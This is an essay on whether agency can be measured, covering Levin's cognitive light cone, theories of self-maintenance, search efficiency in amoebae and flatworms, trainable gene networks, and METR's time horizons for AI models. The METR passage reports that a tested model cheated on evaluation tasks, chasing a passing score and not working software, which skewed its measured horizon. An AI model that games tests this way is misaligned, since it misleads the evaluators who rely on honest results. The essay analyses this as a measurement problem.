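Another charge from the post bears more closely on the two measures. According to a contributor to the online forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, Jaeger accuses Levin of talking about minds in cells to sound opposed to reductionism, then falling back on computation and control loops when asked for an explanation. The framework would then be "vacuous", because it only gives ordinary control loops a grander name.

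The charge is fair for the thermostat, because its set point is already enough to predict what it does, but less fair for tissues, because an experiment could show that training and similar methods don't work on them.

### Four conditions instead of one

In a newer proposal, *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) keep the requirement of self-maintenance but try to make it graded and testable. They separate four conditions that other writers often conflate. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

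| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the structures that direct its own processes | A cell replaces worn-out enzymes |
| Goal-directedness | The system acts to keep itself viable | A cell repairs a tear in its membrane |
| Agency | The system anticipates, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly | A bacterium changes its metabolism before oxygen runs short |
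| Open-endedness | The system changes what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as success | A lineage evolves a new sense and a way of life that depends on it |

The title refers to the fact that living structures wear out. Earlier diagrams of self-production showed which process makes which part, but not when. López-Díaz and Gershenson give each process its own time lag. In a simple version of the idea, suppose that part *i* works for a time *L*ᵢ and that the rest of the system takes a time *τ*ᵢ to replace it. The system can keep itself going only if

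*τ*ᵢ < *L*ᵢ for every part *i* that it can't do without

Anticipation enters here too, because a system that needs a new part tomorrow may have to start making it today.

A thermostat regenerates nothing, so it lacks autonomy. It isn't even goal-directed in this sense, since a warm room doesn't help maintain the device. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour. They argue that if an observer could call something an agent whenever it seems to prefer a certain state, the word would no longer distinguish goals that a system generates itself from goals that a user gives it.

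The proposal differs from Levin's on viruses. Levin and Resnik say that viruses can be agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a virus on its own isn't autonomous, because it can't regenerate everything it needs to continue, although it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host cell. Their answer therefore depends on whether the question is about the virus or the infected cell, which is why they call their approach "scale-explicit", whereas Levin wants a scale-free measure.

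The proposal is nonetheless graded. López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a diagram of the relations in a self-producing system and delete some of those relations to describe simpler systems. A system ranks below another if it has only some of the other's relations. If each has a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher, so the ranking is a partial order, like that of light cones. A theory can therefore have a strict threshold for agency and still allow for degrees on both sides of it.

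The new proposal also has an advantage over the persuadability spectrum, where a system's place depends on what the observer wants. If an experimenter destroys one of a cell's membrane pumps, whether the cell makes another doesn't depend on what the experimenter wants. The proposal is still far from a finished test. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their list of experimental signs provisional, and they accept that drawing a closed diagram doesn't prove that any particular organism works that way.

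### Levin's hybrids

Levin replies that bioengineers can combine living cells and engineered parts in any proportion. In the essay on living things and machines, he asks whether a cyborg made of 50% human cells and 50% engineered circuitry is a machine or a form of life. He thinks the question has no answer as long as people look for a sharp line between the two, since 49% or 51% would be no better a place to draw it than 50%.

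Levin adds that people who deny that living things are machines rarely specify whether they mean last century's machines, today's, or anything engineers could ever build. He also asks why evolution should be the only process that can produce minds, since engineers can use trial and error too. Finally, he imagines an articulate, friendly alien that looks metallic and may have been partly created by other minds, and asks whether we would have to find out what it was made of before deciding how to treat it.

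Jaeger doesn't tie agency to carbon or to natural selection, so these questions have less force against his view than against views that do. He says that living matter differs from other matter in "organization rather than composition", and in *The Cyborg Myth* he allows that selves and minds may exist with utterly alien chemistries. López-Díaz and Gershenson go further, saying that even a nonliving synthetic system could be an agent if it maintained itself and anticipated in the right way. The alien would qualify as an agent under either account if it had the required organisation.

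Levin is also closer to his critics than the dispute suggests. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) start from the puzzle that cells' collective intelligence seems unlike the behaviour of machines, yet depends on molecular events that biologists usually describe in mechanical terms. They attribute the long argument between mechanists and organicists, who stress the organisation of the whole living thing, to this apparent mismatch. In their subtitle, they propose "updating the machine metaphor", which is milder than giving it up.

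In his own essay, Levin places himself among the organicists, alongside Robert Rosen, Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana, whose work Jaeger also builds on. He concedes that most of today's machines lack the architecture of living things, but sees no reason engineers couldn't extend it to new materials. Jaeger said something similar on Brain Inspired, though he thinks such machines are much further off. They still disagree about whether a machine without that architecture can be an agent.

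### Composition and organisation

The argument from hybrids shows that no percentage of living cells marks where agency begins, but how the parts are organised could still matter. Whether an arch of brick and stone stands depends on how its blocks support one another, not on the percentage of brick, and it may collapse if one block is missing.

Two cyborgs could each be half cells and half circuitry. In one, living organs might maintain themselves while the circuits do no more than a hearing aid does. In the other, a computer might keep a mass of cells alive by controlling their food, temperature and acidity. Jaeger could say that only the first maintains itself as a whole, even though both have the same proportion of cells.

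Levin could restate his reply in terms of organisation. Let

*c* = (essential parts that the system makes and repairs itself) ÷ (all its essential parts)

If closure were scored from 0 to 1, a healthy bacterium would score close to 1 and a thermostat 0. A person who depends on a pacemaker would score slightly lower than before the operation, because the body can't make a new battery, but it would be absurd to say that the pacemaker had ended the person's agency. Engineers could presumably build hybrids with many intermediate scores. Anyone who requires closure for agency therefore has to say how much is enough.

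Brain Inspired's host raised a similar problem by asking Jaeger how many neurons a surgeon could replace with devices before the patient became someone else. Jaeger compared this to asking how many grains make a heap of sand. He accepted that the change would be gradual, with a large grey zone, since brains have a lot of spare capacity, but the two ends can still differ when there is a grey zone between them.

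The best case against requiring self-maintenance is a thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined replacing every cell in a person's body with an artificial device that has the same function. Jaeger objects in *The Cyborg Myth* that nobody could list everything a neuron does, because this depends on its history and on the cells around it. He says cells "are not planks", so replacing them is unlike repairing a wooden ship. He also argues that a surgeon could not switch off a living brain while making the changes.

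These are good reasons not to assume that the replacement would work, but they don't settle whether the person would still be an agent if it did. Suppose the person still made plans, kept promises and changed their mind in response to good arguments, but had to visit a technician once a year because the devices couldn't repair themselves. Levin would still place them at the far right of the persuadability spectrum. If Jaeger's requirement is strict, they would no longer be an agent, which is hard to believe of someone who still keeps promises. Self-maintenance may explain how the first agents arose without being necessary for every agent. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that he was "pretty sure" such a replacement would fail at some point, and that only an experiment could show when.

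## Whether the size of a goal can be measured

The cognitive light cone can grade agents only if researchers can measure the size of their goals. Levin sketched the cones of the tick, the dog and the human from general knowledge of these species. To measure the cones, researchers would need a procedure for identifying the largest goal a system can represent and work toward, and units for stating its size, so that two laboratories studying the same animal could compare their results.

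Levin has taken part in two attempts to quantify these ideas. One directly computed a cognitive light cone for cells in a simulated embryo, and the other measured how efficiently organisms solve problems.

### A cone computed in a virtual embryo

Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, used a virtual embryo to test Levin's idea that stress spreading from cell to cell helps build larger Selves. The embryo is a square grid of black and white cells, usually 30 by 30. The cells start in a scrambled order and have to rearrange themselves into a picture of a smiling face.

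A cell is stressed if its colour doesn't match the picture at its position. An unstressed cell with a stressed neighbour sends out a signal for a cell of the colour needed in the neighbour's place. The signal weakens with distance. A stressed cell of that colour moves towards the source of the strongest signal, swapping places with the cells along its path.

Cells that are already in the right place can block a moving cell. In embryos without stress sharing, the moving cell gets stuck at the first obstacle. In embryos with it, the moving cell passes its stress to the cells in its way, and they open a temporary tunnel for it.

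Shreesha and Levin let populations of these embryos evolve for 1,000 generations. In each generation they kept the tenth of embryos closest to the face and replaced the rest with slightly altered copies of the survivors' starting arrangements. Populations with stress sharing produced a perfect face by about generation 400. Those without it reached a score of only 0.91 out of 1 by the end, lower than the 0.975 of a control population whose cells couldn't move and which improved only by mutation. On a larger 50-by-50 grid, no population finished the face in the time available.

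To compute the light cone, Shreesha and Levin followed one embryo of each kind as it developed. At each step they recorded the greatest distance at which one cell dislodged another, and so changed where the dislodged cell would go next.

| Embryo | Radius at the first step | Step at which the radius reached zero |
|---|---|---|
| With stress sharing | 30 units | 85 |
| Without stress sharing | 5 units | 10 |

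They conclude that sharing stress gives cells a larger cone, and that the cone shrinks during development as the embryo moves from large rearrangements to small adjustments.

### Influence and goals in the simulation

The figures are from only one embryo of each kind, so they include no estimate of how much another pair would have differed. A radius of 30 units is also the full width of the grid, so a bigger embryo might have produced a bigger cone.

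It is also doubtful that the radius measures a goal. In their discussion, Shreesha and Levin describe it as the farthest distance that a cell can use as a set point, but they recorded how far away a cell disturbed other cells. Levin redefined the cone in 2022 to separate these two distances.

Reach and goals could easily differ in this simulation. A cell without stress sharing also picks a destination, possibly on the far side of the grid, but gets stuck on the way. Stress sharing may therefore have increased what the cells could achieve without changing the size of their goals. Levin could answer that a goal counts only if the system can work toward it, which a blocked cell can't do. But then any obstacle would shrink the cone, so locking someone in a room, for example, would make their goals smaller.

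The time axis has a similar problem. The figure of 85 steps measures how long the cells kept disturbing one another. It doesn't measure how far ahead they anticipate, because each cell only follows the strongest signal it receives at that moment and doesn't anticipate anything.

The fall to zero is also odd for a measure of goals, because a thermostat set to 20°C still has its goal when the room is already at that temperature. Shreesha and Levin apply their result to ageing and suggest that an adult body maintains itself with "a very small cognitive light cone". This is hard to reconcile with Levin's account of cancer, in which healthy adult tissue has a large cone and a cancer cell has a small one.

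He could reconcile the two by separating the largest error a tissue is correcting now from the largest it could correct. Cells in an intact salamander leg have little to correct, but they would rebuild most of the leg after an amputation. The 2022 definition concerns what cells could correct, while the simulation tracked something closer to what its cells were correcting at the time.

Shreesha and Levin knew the cells' target because they had written it into the program. To see whether an outsider could discover it, they mapped the stress in one embryo as it formed a smiling face and in another as it formed a thumbs-up sign. They scored how closely each map resembled the target, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for an exact match. The score for the thumbs-up sign rose from 0.53 to just over 0.6 during development, while the score for the face fell from almost 0.5 to 0.25. Random patterns scored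 about 0.5 throughout. They concluded that an observer who didn't already know the target probably couldn't work it out from the stress.

This counts against Levin's suggestion that observers should infer a system's goals from what causes it stress. The observer had a complete record of every cell, in a system with only two cell types, and still couldn't identify the goal from it. However, Shreesha and Levin tested only watching the cells, not intervening. An observer who scrambled the finished face several times, and saw the cells restore it each time, would have good evidence that the face was their goal.

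Even an intervention reveals only the goal a system has at the time. In another run, Shreesha and Levin gave the cells a series of targets that began with one eye and ended with the whole face. Stress rose whenever a new target arrived and fell as the cells reached it. Intervening on this embryo early on would have revealed only the goal of making an eye.

### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin measure something else, the advantage that an organism has over blind chance. If *B* is the average cost of solving a problem by random search and *A* is the organism's average cost, its search efficiency is

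*K* = log₁₀(*B* ÷ *A*)

An organism that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional point means it solves the problem with a tenth of the effort.

Suppose a mouse is looking for food in one of 100 identical boxes and, guided by smell, opens two boxes on average before finding it. A searcher that picked a box at random each time, with no memory of earlier picks, would open 100 on average. The mouse's search efficiency is then log₁₀(100 ÷ 2), or about 1.7. A searcher that also picked at random, but never opened the same box twice, would open about 50. The mouse's efficiency compared with this second searcher is only about 1.4, although its behavior hasn't changed.

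Before calculating *K*, a researcher therefore has to describe the problem space. Chis-Ciure and Levin ask for the possible states, the moves between them, the resources each move uses, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of scoring states, and how many steps ahead the system can look. The random searcher has to follow the same rules. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that the result is only as good as this baseline, and think their method has the advantage of forcing researchers to state their assumptions.

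Their simpler example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which can follow a chemical gradient to a patch of nutrients ten cell lengths away in about 100 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin use measurements of how these cells wander without a gradient to estimate that an undirected amoeba would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. This gives a *K* of about 2.2. Another common formula for random movement halves the estimated time, which lowers *K* to about 1.9. The result is fairly stable because everyone can agree on what the amoeba's problem is and how an aimless amoeba moves.

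### Flatworms and barium

In the second example, from 2019, Emmons-Bell and colleagues put flatworms of the species *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks some of the channels that carry ions across cell membranes. In about 83% of the worms, the head disintegrated within three days. The worms began to grow new heads after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance was temporary, since worms that spent 30 days in fresh water lost their heads again when they were put back in barium.

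About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known gene sequences were more active or less active in the new heads than in ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these 2,700 at once. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They imagine 100,000 stem cells each trying one combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take these cells about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, whereas the worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is roughly 10²¹, so *K* is about 21.

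Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption about ten genes, and they cite no experiment showing how many genes have to change. In the table, only the row for ten genes out of 2,700 is theirs. The other rows repeat their arithmetic with different assumptions.

| Genes that have to change together | Genes to choose from | *K* |
|---|---|---|
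| 2 | 2,700 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21 |
| 10 | 138,026 | 38 |

If two genes were enough, the worms would have done hardly better than chance. If they needed ten and had to find them among all their genes, their advantage would be 17 orders of magnitude greater than the published figure.

The baseline also assumes that making nine correct changes is no better than making none. If each correct change helped a little on its own, cells could try one gene at a time and keep whatever worked. Stem cells outnumber the 2,700 genes to try, so on the same assumptions about speed they could test every gene in a single 30-hour round. The worms would be slower than this trial and error, so *K* would be negative.

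The worms' recovery is still remarkable, but the figure of 21 reflects the size of the search space that Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed much more than anything they measured in a worm. They note similarly that, for brains, *K* would change by a large amount depending on whether a researcher chose to have the random search cover the strengths of a circuit's connections or its patterns of firing.

### Efficiency without size

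Even with a perfect baseline, *K* would not measure how large a goal is. The mouse's 100 boxes could be on one table or a kilometre apart. If we count the boxes opened, the distance between them makes no difference. If we measure the distance walked, spreading the boxes out multiplies the mouse's total and the random searcher's total by the same factor, which cancels. Chis-Ciure and Levin want *K* to be scale-free so that they can compare an amoeba with a flatworm, but this also prevents it from distinguishing a large goal from a small one.

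The horizon *H* in their problem space, the number of steps ahead that a system can look, comes closer to the light cone. They estimate it at about 1 for the amoeba and 22,000 for the flatworm. For the amoeba, they divide the time the chemical takes to diffuse across the cell, a third of a second, by a step of about the same length. For the flatworm, they divide one phase of the stem cells' division cycle, six hours, by a step of one second.

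But a phase of the cell cycle lasts six hours whether or not the cell anticipates anything, so the flatworm's figure isn't evidence of foresight. The figure also depends on the length of each step, and would rise to 72,000 with the 0.3-second steps used for the amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe numerical estimates of *H* as educated guesses. Better evidence would come from behaviour, as when a bacterium prepares for a shortage of oxygen that hasn't begun.

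Richard Watson, a co-author of Levin's, has proposed another way to quantify agency. In an essay for the journal *Biological Theory*, he looks at how well a system resolves the "frustrations" between its parts, meaning conflicts in which satisfying one part leaves another worse off. A system shows goal-directed behaviour if it accepts a worse state for a while to reach a better one later. Watson then asks how much more the whole can solve than its parts can. This is close to Levin's idea of a Self, and it involves time because the system has to wait for the better state. But it measures competence, and a system could resolve many conflicts in pursuit of a very small goal.

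Chis-Ciure and Levin make the most practical suggestion in a single sentence of their paper, where they define the cone by the scale of the goal state a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. An experimenter could disturb a system in larger and larger ways and record the largest state it restores. This works well for a salamander's leg, since the experimenter can measure the regrown part with a ruler.

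### Metres, genes and hours

The procedure is harder to apply when the same behaviour fits several goals, because the goals can differ greatly in size. A squirrel that buries an acorn in October may be aiming to have food in February, or only to get the acorn underground. The first goal is months away and the second is about a minute away, but both normally lead to the same digging.

An experimenter could let a squirrel watch someone dig up its acorns. If it collected more to replace them, that would be evidence that it wants food in February, or at least that it wants a full store. If it carried on as before, a smaller goal would be enough to explain why it buries acorns. But a squirrel that wanted food in February might also fail to react, perhaps because it didn't understand what it had seen. Each experiment rules out only some combinations of goals and beliefs, so the size of the cognitive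 light cone should be estimated as a range.

Even when the goal is known, its size depends on the problem space in which the researcher measures it. In ordinary space, the barium-treated flatworm's goal is small, because it is only a head. In the space of gene activity, the same recovery involves changes in perhaps thousands of genes. There is no way to convert millimetres into genes, and even within gene space, the researcher has to choose how to measure distance, for example by counting the genes that changed or by adding up how much each one changed.

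A scale-free measure of goal size is hard to construct. A ratio such as *K* has no units, so it can be used to compare goals in different spaces, but it doesn't show how large each goal is. A length or a duration does show this, but it can only be used to compare goals within one space.

Levin also gives no rule for weighing distance against time, and the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. For example, a bee's largest goal might extend 5 kilometres and 1 hour, while a squirrel's might extend 100 metres and 120 days (2,880 hours).

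| Formula for the size of the cone | Bee | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Distance × time | 5 | 288 |
| Distance² × time | 25 | 28.8 |
| Distance³ × time | 125 | 2.88 |

The squirrel has by far the larger cone if distance counts once, as on the single horizontal axis of Levin's diagram, but the bee has the larger one if distance counts three times, for the three dimensions of space. Both formulas are reasonable, and no fact about bees or squirrels could show which is correct.

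### Choices that come before the measurement

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), AI researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, think that choices of this kind are unavoidable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that every measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer makes independently of the system. They take a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

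An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on how the person is using it. An engineer can likewise treat a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice may change quantities such as the agent's best strategy. The choice of boundary can also change the size of the light cone. A thermostat's largest goal is a warm room, but if the agent also includes the thermostat's owner, its largest goal may be a comfortable old age.

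An agent must also be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, but a bird flapping its wings produces the movement itself. To make this distinction exact, an observer needs a causal model of the situation. Kenton and colleagues, who in 2023 published a method for finding agents in such models, say that whether something counts as an agent depends on which variables the model includes.

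The third condition is normativity, which means having goals. Abel and colleagues point out that anything with outputs can be described as if it had goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem can be stated precisely in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. An observer therefore needs some extra principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

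Finally, an agent must be adaptive, adjusting its actions to what it senses. A program that always turns left at a red sign and right at a green one is adaptive in a frame that counts any change of action in response to what it senses, but not in a frame that counts only changes of rule, because its rule never changes.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame, since a system needs all four properties to be an agent. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

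Abel and colleagues sometimes call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't justify a claim that strong. A reward of zero fits anything a working thermostat might do, so the goal of 20°C is the better description by Dennett's standard of predictive power. They mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame but don't settle on any.

A quantity that depends on a frame can still be measured. If a train travels at 100 km/h and a passenger walks forward through it at 5 km/h, the passenger's speed is 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone with the right instruments can check them. Similarly, a biologist could report which cells count as the system, what disturbances they faced, what state they restored and the method used to measure its size. Another laboratory could then repeat the work.

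However, physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another by adding or subtracting the speed of the train, and nobody has a similar rule for agency. If one researcher measures the cone of a person with a stick and another measures the cone of the person alone, neither can calculate the other's result. So the argument of Abel and colleagues still allows researchers to use the cone within a stated frame, for example to compare the legs of two salamanders. It does much more to undermine comparisons between a salamander's leg, a bee and a computer program, which Levin designed the cone to make.

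### The time horizon of AI models

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, already uses a measure with a similar name. It grades models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

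METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply the chance falls, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

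*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

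Unlike the light cone, the time horizon has a unit, a published procedure and data that other people can reanalyse. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This matters more for the newest results, because Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

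The unit is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The measure also faces the problem of identifying goals. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, which they detected more often than in any public model they had evaluated before. According to R&D World, the horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if the testers discard those attempts. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The testers wrote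 the tasks, as Shreesha and Levin wrote the smiling face, but a model that cheats may be pursuing a different goal from the one they had in mind, such as a passing score instead of a working program.

### Why a week of work is not a week-long goal

METR warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can act on its own. A horizon of one week therefore shouldn't be read as the height of a light cone, which would mean that the model could pursue goals a week away. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model might finish a week's worth of human work in a day. The goal would then be at most a day away when the model started.

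The length of a task and the distance of its goal can differ in people too. Someone can set up a monthly pension payment in ten minutes for a goal thirty years away. Someone else may spend a week on a jigsaw puzzle with no goal beyond finishing it. METR would assign the pension a length of ten minutes and the jigsaw a length of a week, while Levin would give the saver the larger cone. The horizon also has no equivalent of the cone's width. A program that controls one lamp and a program that controls a continent's power grid have the same length if an expert needs the same time to write them.

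The time horizon is more like search efficiency than like the light cone, since the time horizon and search efficiency both measure what a system can accomplish. Neither would change if a system used the same skill to pursue a larger goal.

Long tasks still have some connection to the cone. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one of them. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To complete such a task, a model has to use information from earlier in the work and keep the same target through many steps. A longer horizon is therefore some evidence of a longer working memory, which belongs to the lower half of Levin's original diagram. But the hours a human expert would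 need don't measure how far back that memory extends or how far ahead the model is looking.

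## Whether the intervention that works shows how much agency there is

An observer places a system on the persuadability spectrum by comparing how well different tools work on it, without needing units of distance or time. But a tool can work for reasons that have little to do with agency. The easiest way to control a voice-operated lamp is to say "lamp on", which takes almost no effort and no knowledge of electronics. People also influence one another mostly by talking, and Levin puts people at the far right of the spectrum. Nobody would put the lamp beside them, since a parrot making the right sounds could also switch it on.

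An intervention that works on the lamp shows only that there is a convenient way to control it. Levin's best biological evidence that a successful intervention can show more comes from gene networks.

### Training a gene network

Some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and genes linked in this way form a gene regulatory network. Biologists usually try to change such a network's behavior by rewiring it, for example by deleting a gene. Levin's group has looked for ways to train the network with stimuli without rewiring it.

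In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) searched for memory in 35 published computer models of molecular networks in organisms ranging from bacteria to mammals. Each model uses equations to describe how the amounts of certain molecules, ten on average, rise and fall together. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Hoel, Biswas and colleagues (2020) had already found memory in simpler models, where each gene is either on or off.

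The protocol resembles Ivan Pavlov's, in which a dog learned to salivate at the sound of a bell after repeatedly hearing it with food. In each network, Biswas and colleagues chose three molecules to stand for the food, the bell and the salivation. They checked that stimulating the food molecule produced a response and that stimulating the bell molecule did not. Then they stimulated both together, stopped, and stimulated the bell molecule alone. To stimulate a molecule, they held it at 100 times its normal maximum or at a hundredth of its normal minimum. They counted a response if the salivation molecule's average level doubled or halved.

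In a model with *n* molecules, there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ways to assign the three parts, or 720 when *n* is ten. Biswas and colleagues tried every assignment and looked for five kinds of memory.

| Kind of memory | What the researchers stimulate | What they count as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Food molecule | The response continues after the stimulus stops |
| Pairing | Food and bell molecules together | The response continues after the stimuli stop |
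| Transfer | Food molecule | The bell molecule now works |
| Associative | Food and bell molecules together | The bell molecule now works |
| Consolidation | Food and bell molecules together | The bell molecule works, but only after a delay |

Of the 35 models, 31 had at least one kind of memory, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four molecules. The paper's discussion says all 35 had memory, which doesn't match its results. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks than in 500 random networks that Biswas and colleagues built with ten molecules each and a similar pattern of connections. Thirty of the biological networks had simple memories. After much longer waits, 18 of these still had at least half of their simple memories, and eight had lost them all.

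Biswas and colleagues also found that 27 of the models habituated, which they compare to the way a drug stops working after long use. In 17 of these, they could restore the response by stimulating another molecule. If living cells behave the same way, a doctor might restore a drug's effect with a well-timed dose of a different drug, without changing the patient's genes.

### What the network has learned

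The simplest of these memories requires very little. Let *x* be the activity of a molecule, measured from some midpoint, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *u*

where *u* is a stimulus from outside. With no stimulus, *x* settles at either −1 or 1. If it starts at −1, a long enough pulse of *u* = 1 pushes it past the midpoint, and it then stays at 1 after the pulse ends. A ballpoint pen does much the same when someone clicks it and the nib stays out. Biswas and colleagues make a similar comparison with the latch, an electronic circuit that holds its state, and suggest that feedback loops may explain some of the simple memories. Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*, measure memory in cell networks simply as a change of state that follows a temporary stimulus, which is a good description of the pen.

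Associative memory is more demanding, because the bell molecule has to gain an effect it lacked before. This is an association only if the effect came from pairing the bell molecule with the food molecule. The test for transfer memory shows that stimulating the food molecule alone can also make the bell molecule effective. If the same three molecules pass both tests, the network has changed but hasn't linked the bell with the food.

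The networks were also poor at learning more than one association. When Biswas and colleagues trained a second association after the first, every network lost both. When they trained two at once, only two biological networks kept both in any combination, compared with roughly half of the random networks. Biswas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have adapted biological networks to particular functions, leaving them little capacity for extra memories.

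The comparison with random networks is also weakened by a difference in equations. The random networks all use one type of equation for genes, whereas many of the biological models describe reactions between proteins or other molecules, so part of the difference in memory could come from the equations and not from evolution. A closer control would keep each biological model's equations and shuffle its connections.

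More importantly, none of the five tests gives the network a reward. The "food" is a molecule that already changes the response, and nothing in the protocol shows that the network works to obtain it. A network could pass every test without having a goal, and so without being an agent. Operant conditioning, in which behaviour changes because of its consequences, would be better evidence. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Re-training molecular networks*, a page about a grant to Levin, lists it among at least six forms of learning found in models of gene networks. Even then, a researcher would have to show that the consequence matters to the network beyond changing the numbers in the model.

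It is also unclear whether training would be more efficient than editing a gene. A pigeon trainer doesn't need to know how the bird's brain works, but Biswas and colleagues found the right molecules because they had each network's equations and a computer that could try every combination. Without such a model, someone working on a living cell might spend more effort finding the right stimuli than editing a gene.

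Levin's group has another argument that training reveals more than a way to control a system. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, measured causal emergence, the degree to which a network is more than the sum of its parts. Training increased it in 29 biological models. They take this to mean that learning can make an agent more real, over and above its parts, so on their view training would help create the agency it detects.

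*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* describes stimuli that erase a network's memories, and reports that the gains in causal emergence remained after the memories were gone. Causal emergence therefore doesn't measure what the network remembers. It may still indicate how closely the parts work together, but a network can be closely integrated without pursuing a goal.

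### Learning in living cells

So far, the evidence that gene networks can be trained seems to come from models. Biswas and colleagues studied each network in isolation, and note that it might behave differently inside an organism. Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Levin from April 2022 to March 2026 to run biological experiments on the question, and says the learning still has to be verified in the laboratory.

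Some whole cells clearly do learn to ignore things. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell about a millimetre long, contracts when someone taps its dish but responds less and less as the taps continue. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) found that two drugs that block protein production speed up this learning, contrary to their effect in animals. The same training therefore works on *Stentor* and on animals, although the mechanism seems to differ, so an intervention's success can show what a system is able to do without showing how it does it.

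It is less certain whether single cells can learn an association. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue that it is time to reconsider the question. They write that early twentieth-century biologists debated it and mostly concluded that single cells can't, dismissing experiments that suggested otherwise as unrepeatable or open to a simpler explanation.

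Samuel Gershman has since tried the experiment on *Stentor*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, a few dozen cells received a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, with the pair repeated every 45 seconds. After ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, though the response faded as the pairs continued. Strong taps might also make a cell more responsive to any tap, so the important comparison is with cells that receive the same taps unpaired.

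Other experiments on ciliates, the group of single-celled organisms that includes *Stentor*, have had conflicting results. In one described in Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*, ciliates learned to respond to a tone that had come with an electric shock. They remembered for at least 24 hours and stopped responding when the tone kept coming without the shock. Other experimenters who used shocks or heat found no associative learning.

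Even human cells outside the brain are sensitive to how stimuli are spaced. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* reports work by Kukushkin and colleagues on cells that included kidney cells. Chemical stimuli separated by minutes switched on genes linked to memory, while stimuli without gaps did not. This resembles the way people remember more when they spread their studying out. But *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for this spacing effect and for habituation. If a small circuit is enough, a cell can respond to training without having many of the other traits we associate with a trainable animal.

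### Three ways to change a language model

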